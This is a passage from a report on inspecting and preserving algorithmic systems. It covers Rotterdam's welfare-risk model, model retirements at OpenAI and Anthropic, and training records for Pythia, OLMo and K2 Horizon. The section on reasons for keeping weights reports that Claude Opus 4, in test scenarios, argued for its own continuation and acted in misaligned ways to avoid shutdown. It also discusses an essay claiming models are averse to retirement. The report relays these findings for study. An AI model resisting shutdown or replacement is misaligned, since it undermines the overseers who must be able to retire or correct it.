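The controlled test removes this difficulty by requiring the probabilities to be equal for people whose other characteristics, C, are the same:

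P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

To test how sex affected the model's scores, the journalists made two copies of the data. They changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, left the other variables alone and scored both copies. Any difference between a person's two scores must come from the change of sex. Some variables had to change together, because a person cannot be childless and have two children. The journalists found more than 130 rules linking variables in this way by studying the source code and the data.

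| Attribute | Simple test | Controlled test |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women's average score about 0.01 higher than men's | Women's average almost 0.02 higher; women 1.25 times as likely to be flagged |
| Dutch language requirement | People who had not passed almost twice as likely to be flagged as those who had | More than 1.5 times as likely as people who had passed 720 days earlier |
| Age | Scores fall with age | Age alone moves the average between 0.45 and 0.559 |
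| Parenthood | Parents over-represented among the flagged by a factor of almost 1.7 | Parents of one child over-represented by a factor of 1.09 |

The results for sex and parenthood show why both tests are useful. Women in the data tended to have other attributes that lowered their scores, so the gap between men's and women's average scores understated the effect of sex by about half. Having a child, by contrast, had little effect by itself, and most of the gap between parents and non-parents came from things that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

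Language had a larger effect when the journalists changed several variables together. People were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged when every measure of their Dutch was set to poor as when every measure was set to good. The court of audit had rightly reported that the literacy variable could cause bias, and the model file allowed the journalists to measure it.

Both tests need the model file. The simple test also needs real records, because it depends on which attributes occur together in real people. The controlled test needs plausible records, which could be artificial, so *How We Did It* describes the real training data as helpful but not essential.

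The real data did help to explain the result for age. People under 27 should have numbered about 880 if the training data had reflected the city's welfare population, but there were only 52. The model had therefore learned its most influential pattern from very few young people. (A histogram of ages, which the city was willing to release, would probably have been enough to show this.)

### A typical man becomes "Sara"

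To show how the attributes combine, the journalists invented Sara, a single mother of two who has recently left a long relationship and is struggling to pay her bills. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* starts with a typical 30-year-old man on welfare and changes his attributes to hers step by step. The ranking runs from 1 to 30,000, and anyone above about 27,000 is at risk of investigation.

| Change to the record | Places moved | New position |
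|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 16,815 |
| Male to female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

Sara differs from the man in only eight of the 315 variables. He crosses the cutoff only when the money problems are added to the other changes. Because the effects depend on one another, the journalists would probably have assigned a different number of places to each change if they had made the changes in another order.

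Sara's positions are also estimates, because the journalists did not have the scores of Rotterdam's 30,000 recipients. The city gave them the mean and standard deviation, and they generated 30,000 artificial scores to match, assuming a normal distribution. The direction of each change in her position, however, comes from the real model.

They also combined Sara's attributes with those of a migrant who speaks little Dutch. When they gave everyone in the training data this combined profile, more than 26% of the records were above the threshold, over five times the share for a single Dutch man. With a lower threshold, meant to approximate the one in use, the share for the combined profile was nearly 50%.

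### The training data that the city did not mean to release

Rotterdam had refused to disclose the training data on privacy grounds. It sent a web page of histograms instead, one for each variable. When the journalists looked at the page's source code, they found the individual records used to draw the charts. The city confirmed the mistake and reported it to its privacy officer.

The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. But they described people's mental health, addictions, debts and relationships, and hundreds of details about one person may be enough to identify them. Lighthouse moved the file to a secure location, restricted access and took advice from privacy experts and media lawyers. It decided to use the data under the exemptions for journalism in European data-protection law and delete it after publication. Rotterdam also asked for the data to be deleted.

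Lighthouse published its materials and results so readers could check its work, along with a synthetic dataset that imitates the statistical patterns in the real data but contains no real people. Most tests gave similar results on the synthetic data, but in a simple comparison of men and women, men were slightly more likely to be flagged, whereas women were over-represented among those flagged in the real data. A later inspector with only the public files could repeat the controlled test for sex and find an effect in the same direction, but could not confirm which sex the model flagged more often in the real records.

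The basement computer would have suited an archive better. Inspectors could have run new tests on the real records without taking any away, and the city would have had less reason to withhold the labels recording whether each person had broken the rules.

### Scores and real investigations

Without those labels, the journalists could not find out whether the model was wrong about some groups more often than others. They knew that it gave women higher scores, but not whether women with high scores had broken the rules as often as men with the same scores. They also could not tell whether the people it flagged in practice had done anything wrong. Rotterdam refused to supply this information.

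A group may get higher scores because its members break the rules more often. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, Algorithm Audit's advice on a model for re-examining welfare recipients, lists age among the criteria that authorities may use. But the labels alone would not have shown whether more frequent rule-breaking explained a group's higher scores. The city had chosen some people for investigation at random, some after anonymous tips and some because they belonged to a category under review that year. If it had looked harder at one group, it would have found more offences there. A fair test would need the results for people chosen at random, and the journalists did not know which records those were.

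The way the city chose its cases also affected the scores. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those investigated at random. This made scores in the training data higher than in the city at large, which also raised the journalists' threshold. The journalists got similar results with other thresholds, but their percentages are not the rates at which Rotterdam investigated people.

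Explaining what happened to a particular person is even harder, because the city still selected people by other methods while the model was running. Lighthouse asked welfare recipients to use their right of access under data-protection law to request their scores and the variables behind them. Those scores could also be compared with the model file's output to check that it was the file the city had used.

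Lighthouse gave Rotterdam three weeks to respond to its results. The city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of variables four times before withdrawing the model. It now regarded the language variables as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, although it noted that some Dutch-born residents also have poor literacy. In 2021 Richard Moti, a Rotterdam politician, had insisted that there was no bias in the model's input or output. The city said it had released so much because it wanted to be open and to learn from others. It was working on a replacement that would be as transparent as possible, but declined to share details.

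## What was lost with Codex and what was kept with Claude Opus 3

Lighthouse Reports could test Rotterdam's model after its suspension because the city had handed over the model file. Companies rarely hand over the files for their hosted language models, so once a model is retired, outsiders depend on what the company keeps and whom it allows to use it. OpenAI withdrew its Codex models in March 2023 with three days' notice. Anthropic gave six months' notice before it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, promised to keep the weights, and still lets some people use the model.

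### Three days' notice

Codex was a family of language models that wrote computer code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023), OpenAI based it on GPT-3, trained it mainly on public code from GitHub, and had offered it since 2021 as a free, limited beta. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw four Codex models, including code-davinci-002, on 23 March.

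A user copied OpenAI's email into *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on the company's forum. The email said OpenAI was retiring Codex because the newer GPT-3.5 models had improved at coding, and it told all customers to move to another model, preferably GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some could not switch easily, because Codex continued whatever text it received, while GPT-3.5 Turbo took its input as a conversation. The replacement also accepted only about half as much text at a time, which was too little for one user's prompts.

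Losing Codex also made it harder for researchers to check published results. In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor estimated that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex, based on 96 computer-science preprints written after August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract. They thought this was an undercount because it missed papers published elsewhere and papers still in draft, though the search may also have included papers that mention Codex without depending on it. Anyone who repeated one of these studies on a newer model and got a different result could not tell whether the models differed or the original paper was wrong.

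Logan Kilpatrick, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that Codex had been free and in a limited beta from the start. Businesses should expect a beta to end, but that doesn't help a reader who wants to check a published result. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "We didn't realize how much people liked this model." He relented and said the company would keep supporting Codex for researchers.

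Narayanan and Kapoor were not satisfied. Researchers had to apply for access through a form, and OpenAI did not explain who counted as a researcher, how long they would wait or how many it would approve. Access would last only "for a limited period of time".

code-davinci-002 ran for months after its official end. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure on 2 June. In July OpenAI announced the model's shutdown a second time, now for 4 January 2024. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, had its own timetable. A May 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists 5 July 2024 as the end date for existing customers.

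A historian who relied on the March 2023 entry in OpenAI's *Deprecations* would therefore get the date wrong for approved researchers and for Azure customers. The entry also names GPT-4o as the recommended replacement, but the email had recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o did not exist until 2024, so OpenAI must have changed the entry later. Archivists need dated copies of pages like this one, saved while the model is in service.

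OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it still has the Codex weights. If it does, only access has been lost, and the company could restore it.

### Whether GPT-4 had got worse

A few months after the Codex announcement, researchers were arguing about two models that OpenAI had not yet withdrawn. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared snapshots (dated versions) of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from March and June 2023. They sent both versions the same questions, kept the randomness low and left OpenAI's standing instructions at their default. The revised paper gives these results for GPT-4, among others:

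| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers, correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs that passed their tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same programs with extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Questions that need several searches, exact answers | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Medical licensing questions, correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
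| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |

Between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of the answers to the opinion survey changed, which is more than chance can explain. When Chen and colleagues gave the survey to the same version twice, 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued, in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that the results from which many readers concluded GPT-4 had got worse showed changed behaviour and no loss of ability. A model gets its abilities from pre-training, which is long and expensive and which companies do not repeat. Fine-tuning comes afterwards, costs much less and affects how the model responds. Regular fine-tuning can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal while its abilities stay much the same.

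The results for code support them. The June version put triple quotation marks around its programs, a common way to format code for display, and the marks made the programs fail. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version did better than the March one. Formatting also explains part of the improvement on questions that need several searches. In one example, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in a form the surrounding program could not read.

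The results on prime numbers are harder to settle because the first version of the study tested only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all numbers prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. A test made up only of primes would therefore show a steep drop in accuracy from March to June, even if neither version could tell primes from composites.

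The revised study includes 500 composites as well as 500 primes, and a large gap remains. But the two groups chose their composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. A model that checked for small factors and called everything else prime would do badly on the first set and well on the second. The March version may have worked roughly like this, since it rejected 16,450 because the number is even.

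The two groups also disagreed about whether the March version was really testing numbers. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and judged the logic mostly sound. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to an answer that listed the divisors to try and then stated, without doing any division, that none worked. The June version usually gave a one-word answer even when prompted to think step by step.

A different prompt might have made the June version work through the steps again, but testing this would require running new prompts on both versions. In 2023 anyone could do so, because OpenAI still offered the snapshots and Chen and colleagues had published their prompts and the models' answers. OpenAI closed both GPT-3.5 snapshots in September 2024 and the March snapshot of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026. A reader can still strip the quotation marks from the published programs and grade them again, but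 the published answers do not show how the March version would have handled a number or a prompt that nobody tried.

Researchers are worse off if they never had a dated version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. To investigate the cause, they would need to run the earlier and later versions side by side, but they cannot request the earlier one using the name alone.

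### Anthropic's promise to keep weights

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it deploys from then on for significant internal use, for at least the lifetime of the company (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025).

Anthropic will also write a post-deployment report on each model it deprecates and store the report with the model's weights. Staff interview the model in one or more sessions about its development, use and deployment, and record all its answers, including any preferences about future models. The report also includes the company's analysis of the deployment. Anthropic does not promise to publish the reports or to act on the preferences.

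Anthropic first tried the retirement interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were mostly neutral but included requests for a standard interview procedure and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

These interviews are weak evidence of what a model prefers, if it prefers anything. Anthropic warns that the context and the model's confidence that the interview is genuine can both bias the answers. The interviews may be more useful to an archive as recorded answers to known questions. If Anthropic asked each question several times and kept the settings, a later inspector could use the answers as reference outputs.

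### Claude Opus 3 after its retirement

Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it on 5 January 2026. It was the first model to go through the full procedure. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that all paying subscribers can still use the model on Anthropic's chat site, and that anyone can apply to use it through the API, which lets other programs query the model. Anthropic intends to approve applications liberally. It chose Opus 3 for continued access because many users and researchers found it especially interesting.

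In its interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings", so Anthropic also gave it a newsletter. Staff review and post its essays but do not edit them. The essays will add to the record of how the model writes if Anthropic keeps the prompts, which it planned to vary.

For an inspector, API access is the most useful part of what was kept with Claude Opus 3, because a program can send thousands of fixed prompts and save the answers without the instructions and tools that the company adds on a chat site. Anthropic still decides who gets access.

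Anthropic has not promised to place a copy with an outside body, and its commitment to keep the weights may end if the company fails. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic should also commit to ensuring that others can take over the weights in that case and hold them until they are safe to release. This would cost little now and would remove the most obvious weakness. The existing commitment covers only weights and reports, so it does not oblige Anthropic to keep the software, standing instructions or filters that ran with the model.

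Nor has Anthropic promised continued access to every model. A copy of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* from 3 December 2026 gives the dates of the retirements that followed:

| Model | Notice | Retirement | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 19 December 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 62 |
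| Claude Haiku 3 | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and most of the later models got little more than that. The page lists no continued access for any of them, but it also omits the arrangement for Opus 3, so there may be other exceptions. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run, so some of these models may have lasted longer there, as code-davinci-002 did on Azure. Anthropic hopes to make its past models publicly available again at some point.

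### What other companies promise

OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI do not seem to have made a comparable promise to keep their retired models' weights. OpenAI now gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months' notice for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. It may withdraw a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice, so a free beta like Codex could still disappear quickly. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. The policy does not cover what happens to the weights. A user asks OpenAI to publish a clear policy on this in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on the company's forum, and other users have campaigned for the release of GPT-4o's weights.

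Google will automatically send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). This keeps applications running, but it could mislead a researcher who reruns an old experiment, because the script would finish normally with answers from another model. Anthropic's service returns an error for a retired model, which is safer for research.

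Meta and xAI have published the weights of some of their models. xAI released Grok-1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when Elon Musk promised to release Grok 3 within about six months, according to Jiang's *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. Musk repeated the promise in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). Once many people have downloaded a model, its survival no longer depends on its maker. But nobody is required to keep a copy, and releasing some models doesn't commit a company to releasing the rest.

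### The files in a frozen copy

Besides the weights, a complete frozen copy holds each of these parts that the system used.

| Part | What it does | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Describes the model's structure, such as the number and size of its layers | The program cannot tell how to use the weights |
| Tokenizer | Converts text to numbers and back | The model gets the wrong numbers and produces nonsense |
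| Chat template | Marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends | The model may answer badly or write the user's next message itself |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Tone, refusals and use of tools may differ |
| Sampling defaults | Set how the program picks each next piece of text and when it stops | Answers may vary more or less than they used to |
| Adapters | Add small sets of weights that adapt a model to a task | The inspector gets the general model instead of the adapted one |
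| External filters | Block or alter requests and answers outside the model | The revived system may answer requests that the original refused |

The chat template is easy to overlook because users never see it. Codex did not need one, since it just continued a text. A chat model is trained on conversations in a particular format, with markers between the turns, so an inspector who leaves out the markers is testing it on a kind of input that was rare in its training.

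Adapters depend on the model they modify. A user who fine-tunes a hosted model may own the training examples, but OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base models.

Filters can make it hard to tell why a system's answers changed. When GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions in June 2023, Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the refusals came from new weights or a separate program. If an archive held both the model and its filter, an inspector could switch the filter off and compare the answers. A company may also retire a filter before the model it protects. OpenAI withdrew its text-moderation models in October 2025, and any application that relied on them had to change its filter even if it kept the same language model.

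Sampling defaults are becoming harder for outsiders to record. Chen and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how often the program picks a less likely word, to 0.1. Anthropic removed this setting and two related ones from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Users of that version get the values Anthropic chooses, and only Anthropic can record them.

A company can change most of these parts without touching the weights, so each one needs its own version number and the dates when it was in use. Otherwise an inspector might combine a system prompt from June with a filter from March and run a system that the company never used.

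### The cost of storing a model and of running it

One copy of a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in two bytes, would take up 10¹² × 2 = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes. The configuration, tokenizer and prompts would add almost nothing.

To answer questions quickly, the service has to hold all the weights in the memory of its accelerators, the chips that do the calculations. If each accelerator has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, the service needs at least 25 to hold 2,000 GB of weights. The real number is higher because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Operators often install accelerators in groups of eight, which would bring the total to 32.

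Grok-1 is a real, smaller example. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, reports that the model has 314 billion parameters, is a 318 GB download and probably needs 320 GB of accelerator memory. The download works out to about one byte per parameter, half as much as in the hypothetical model, and 320 GB would fill four 80 GB accelerators.

Prices vary by supplier, but suppose storage costs $20 per terabyte per month and an accelerator costs $2 per hour. Storing three copies of the hypothetical two-terabyte model then costs 3 × 2 × $20 × 12 = $1,440 a year. Running it on 25 accelerators all year costs 25 × $2 × 8,760 = $438,000, about 300 times as much. Even if storage cost three times as much and accelerators a third as much, running the model would still cost over thirty times as much as storing it.

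This is why a company can reasonably stop serving a model but has little excuse for deleting it. Anthropic retires models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number, but it calls keeping the weights "a small and low-cost first step".

As a middle course, an archive could keep many models in storage and load each one only when researchers had booked time on it. At the same assumed prices, running the hypothetical model for one week a year would cost $8,400. The archive would also have to pay staff to keep the software working.

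### Reasons for keeping weights

Anthropic lists research, users, safety and the possible welfare of models as reasons to reduce the harm of retiring them. The case for research is the strongest, because Codex and the argument over GPT-4 show what researchers cannot do without the original model. Users attached to a model gain nothing from a stored file unless somebody runs it. But OpenAI explains in *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* that retiring models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use.

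The safety argument for preserving weights comes from tests with fictional scenarios. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and that it engaged in "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the scenario left it no other way to avoid shutdown. A model may have less reason to resist retirement if it treats it as less final because its weights will survive. This is plausible, but the tests do not show that a promise to preserve the weights has this effect. Anthropic could check by running the same scenarios with and without telling the model about the promise.

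Anthropic calls the welfare argument the most speculative. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay written for the research group Anima Labs but not reviewed by it, takes the argument much further. It claims that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to being retired. Newer models show less aversion, and Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. This evidence comes largely from what models write about themselves, which depends heavily on training and on how the question is worded. Still, nobody can reverse a deletion if the welfare argument later turns out to be right. Keeping the weights costs little and leaves the choice open, but a stored model does not run, so storage would only partly satisfy any interest the model has in continuing.

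### Theft, misuse and low demand

Low demand for an old model is a good reason not to run it all year, but it hardly affects the case for storing it. OpenAI underestimated the demand for Codex, as Altman's apology shows. Usage at retirement is also a poor guide to what historians will want later. ELIZA's printout, for example, lay in a box until 2021.

Theft is a more serious objection. Two terabytes of weights fit on a portable drive, and a thief can run the model without its filters and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. Thieves may want an old model less than a new one, but any dangerous knowledge in it may remain dangerous. The companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. They also agreed to limit access to people whose jobs require it, watch for insider threats and work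 with the weights in a secure environment.

A retired model is easier to protect than one in service because it does not have to be on a networked computer. The archive can encrypt each copy, store it offline and divide the key among several people, so that no single employee can decrypt a copy. But losing the key is as bad as losing the weights, so the archive would need to keep backups of the key in separate places and check from time to time that it can still decrypt and load the model. Each check takes the weights out of storage for a while, so the archive has to balance the risk of theft against the risk of finding out too late that a copy is useless.

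Supervised access reduces the risk of misuse. Researchers send questions to a model on the archive's computers and take away the answers, while staff record the sessions and block dangerous requests. Rotterdam briefly agreed to something similar with the computer in its basement, and Anthropic's applications for Opus 3 work on the same principle. But Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints about the Codex form apply too. Published criteria, a time limit for decisions and an appeal to someone outside the company would help. For research that requires changing the weights or examining them directly, the archive would have to let researchers work on the files inside its secure environment.

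## The training records of Pythia, OLMo and K2 Horizon

An inspector with a frozen copy of a model can ask it new questions, but the final weights contain little evidence of how the makers built it. Learning that requires the training record, which the makers have to keep while they train the model.

### What a training record contains

A training record should include the documents the model learned from, the order in which the training program used them and the code that selected them. Developers throw away much of the text they collect, so a small change to a filter can change what the model learns. The software that collects the text also matters, because a new retry policy can alter a dataset even if the sources and the training code stay the same (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*).

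The record also needs the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the batch size (how much text each step uses). It needs the random seed, which is the number from which a program generates its "random" choices, including the starting weights and the shuffling of the data. It should also list the software versions and the number and type of processors.

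During training, the program logs the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, and saves checkpoints. A full checkpoint holds the weights and the optimizer state, mainly running averages that the program uses to decide how to adjust each weight. Developers can resume training without the optimizer state, but the weights then change differently than they would have with it.

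Programs can log most of these things automatically, but people have to write down why they stopped a run or changed a setting. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore note in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) that data preparation often consists of one-off commands that people later forget. They want their logging tool to save every console command with its output, and they think developers neglect such records because keeping them is extra work with no immediate benefit.

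### Meta's logbook for OPT-175B

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model about as large as GPT-3, and published the logbook its engineers had kept during training. Zhang, Roller and colleagues summarize the run in *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* (2022). The team used 992 accelerators for about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service. It also estimated that there were over 70 automatic restarts.

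The loss also shot up several times. The engineers usually responded by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. They also tightened the limit on the size of each adjustment, tried a simpler optimizer but dropped it when progress stalled, and switched to a newer version of their training software mid-run. The planned settings are therefore wrong for much of the run. Outsiders can follow the engineers' decisions closely, but they cannot repeat any part of the training because Meta did not release the training data it had assembled.

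### Pythia's checkpoints and data order

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia in 2023 to study how language models change during training. Pythia includes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size once on the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text, and once on a version of the Pile without duplicates. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words and pieces of words. According to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), this is just under one pass through the Pile or about one and a half passes through the version without duplicates.

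EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model. One is from before training, ten are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 are from every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The order of the sequences was the same for all models trained on the same version of the data, and EleutherAI published code that reconstructs that order. A researcher can therefore identify exactly which text a model had trained on by any checkpoint and which text came next.

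In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman and colleagues used Pythia to test whether a small model can predict what a large one will memorise. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of sequences from its training data and counted a sequence as memorised if the model continued it with exactly the next 32 tokens. The 70-million-parameter model had memorised only about 20% of the sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model had, although the larger model had memorised about 96% of the smaller one's sequences. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figures were about 80% and 88%. A developer who wants to know whether a large model will memorise private text therefore can't rely on a small one. The researchers also tested early checkpoints of the large model as predictors.

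This experiment needed the exact training text, because a model cannot have memorised a sequence it never trained on. The models also shared a training order, so they had all last trained on a given sequence at the same point.

The Pythia team also took checkpoints from 21 billion tokens before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text and repeated the rest of the training. The retrained models showed less gender bias on standard tests. Because the rest of the data and its order were the same, the pronouns are the most likely explanation.

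### What Ai2 and IFM publish

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, makes the Olmo models (formerly written OLMo). The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi makes K2 Horizon. Both publish far more of their training records than most developers do.

| Release | Checkpoints | Data | Logs | Missing or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (2025), up to 32 billion parameters | From all stages of training | All training data | Training logs | Some additions came after the launch |
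| Olmo Hybrid (March 2026), 7 billion | Intermediate checkpoints, plus the model after each main stage | Named public datasets for each stage | Promised | Logs "coming soon" on the model card |
| Olmicro (30 November 2026), 275 million to 2.7 billion | 1,707 across five models | Training data | Logs, test results, shorter architecture experiments | Checkpoints between the start and step 1,000 |
| K2 Horizon (September to November 2026), 0.9 to 375 billion | 380 across six models | 21.6 TB of pre-training data | 58 training runs | Data for later stages, published only as code that can generate it |

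All four releases include weights and training code. The entry for Olmo 3 is based on Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by a member of the project. For Olmo Hybrid, Ai2 (2026) announced the checkpoints and code in its March newsletter, and the note about the logs comes from the model card, Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B*.

Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents the new suite as a successor to Pythia, whose largest model scores about as well as chance on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. Ai2 saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, except during the final long-text training stage, when it saved the four smaller models every 5,000 steps. Ai2 suggests that researchers resume training from these checkpoints or use them to compare training methods from the same starting point. Its overview of that week's releases also lists shorter experiments, which are a valuable addition because developers rarely publish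 the designs they tried before settling on one.

IFM launched K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026. IFM's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that the release included training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, according to CNA, but this was not yet true of all six models. A day later, two links to the datasets returned an access error, according to KIberblick's *K2 Horizon* (2026). IFM was still only promising the flagship's intermediate checkpoints, data and training code on its model card, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*. The card for the 32-billion-parameter model, IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B FP8*, lacked even the final version of that model. IFM described the intermediate checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model as already available.

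By November IFM had released much more. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), links to 380 checkpoints and five pre-training datasets. For the later stages of training, IFM provides the programs that built the data and tells readers to regenerate it. But a program that uses a language model to write examples will probably produce different ones the next time it runs, and it may not run at all once that model has been retired. An archivist who wants the data that IFM used would have to get it from IFM.

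### A finding that depended on checkpoints

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (September 2026) uses Pythia and OLMo 2 checkpoints to find out when language models start using the particular text they are given. Models do this through attention, which brings in information from earlier in the text. The study compares each checkpoint with a simplified version that replaces what attention would compute for that text with an average. The difference between their losses measures how much the text-specific computation helps.

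Early in training it did not help at all. At 0.13 billion tokens, the gap was −0.001 nats (the study's unit of loss) for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and −0.006 for the 12-billion-parameter one. For OLMo 2 7B, it was +0.003 at 0.63 billion tokens. By the end of training, the three gaps were between 2.49 and 2.81 nats. A gap of 2.49 nats means the full model gave the correct next token about twelve times as much probability, on geometric average.

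The final weights could show only the gap at the end of training. The researchers could see the earliest part of training only in Pythia, because EleutherAI saved many checkpoints in the first few hundred steps. Each Pythia training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so 0.13 billion tokens is roughly step 64. An archive whose first checkpoint is from step 1,000 would miss this part. OLMo 2 has better coverage later in training, with 29 checkpoints in a stretch where Pythia has ten.

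*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) also uses checkpoints from both families. It finds that improvement on false-belief tasks, which test whether a model can track a character's mistaken beliefs, depends on the model's size and how much text it has trained on.

### Why a retrained model is not a copy

Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, writes that people can retrain these models from scratch using what Ai2 has published. Retraining will almost certainly produce a slightly different model, so the checkpoints are worth keeping even if the data, code and settings survive.

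One reason is the rounding described earlier, which depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In a large training run, thousands of processors calculate parts of each adjustment, and the program adds the parts together. The order can depend on which processor finishes first, how many there are and which version of the software is running. Each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so a tiny difference can grow over hundreds of thousands of steps.

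IFM's records show that resuming from the same checkpoint did not always produce the same run. Near step 199,555 of the flagship's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and IFM resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. It did this ten times in all. Six of the attempts reached step 199,538. In five of them the loss jumped again, starting between steps 199,538 and 199,542, but in the sixth it did not. The runs had diverged within about forty steps of the checkpoint.

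A programmer can often make a short training run of a small model repeat exactly by using the same machine, the same software and slower routines that fix the order of addition. Cesarano and Monperrus's claim that nobody can reproduce trained weights bit for bit is therefore too strong for small models. It is fair for a run that lasts for months on hardware that keeps failing, and a later inspector is unlikely to have the same hardware anyway.

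A retrained model is better treated as a related model than as a copy of the original. Interconnects reported at the time of the first OLMo release that Ai2 had trained four models with 7 billion parameters from the same starting weights, using both AMD and Nvidia hardware. The models also differed in how much training they received and how it ended, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the hardware. EleutherAI later trained versions of Pythia with different random seeds. *DistDNA* (2026), a study of ways to identify a language model from its output, lists eight such versions of the 160-million-parameter model as separate models.

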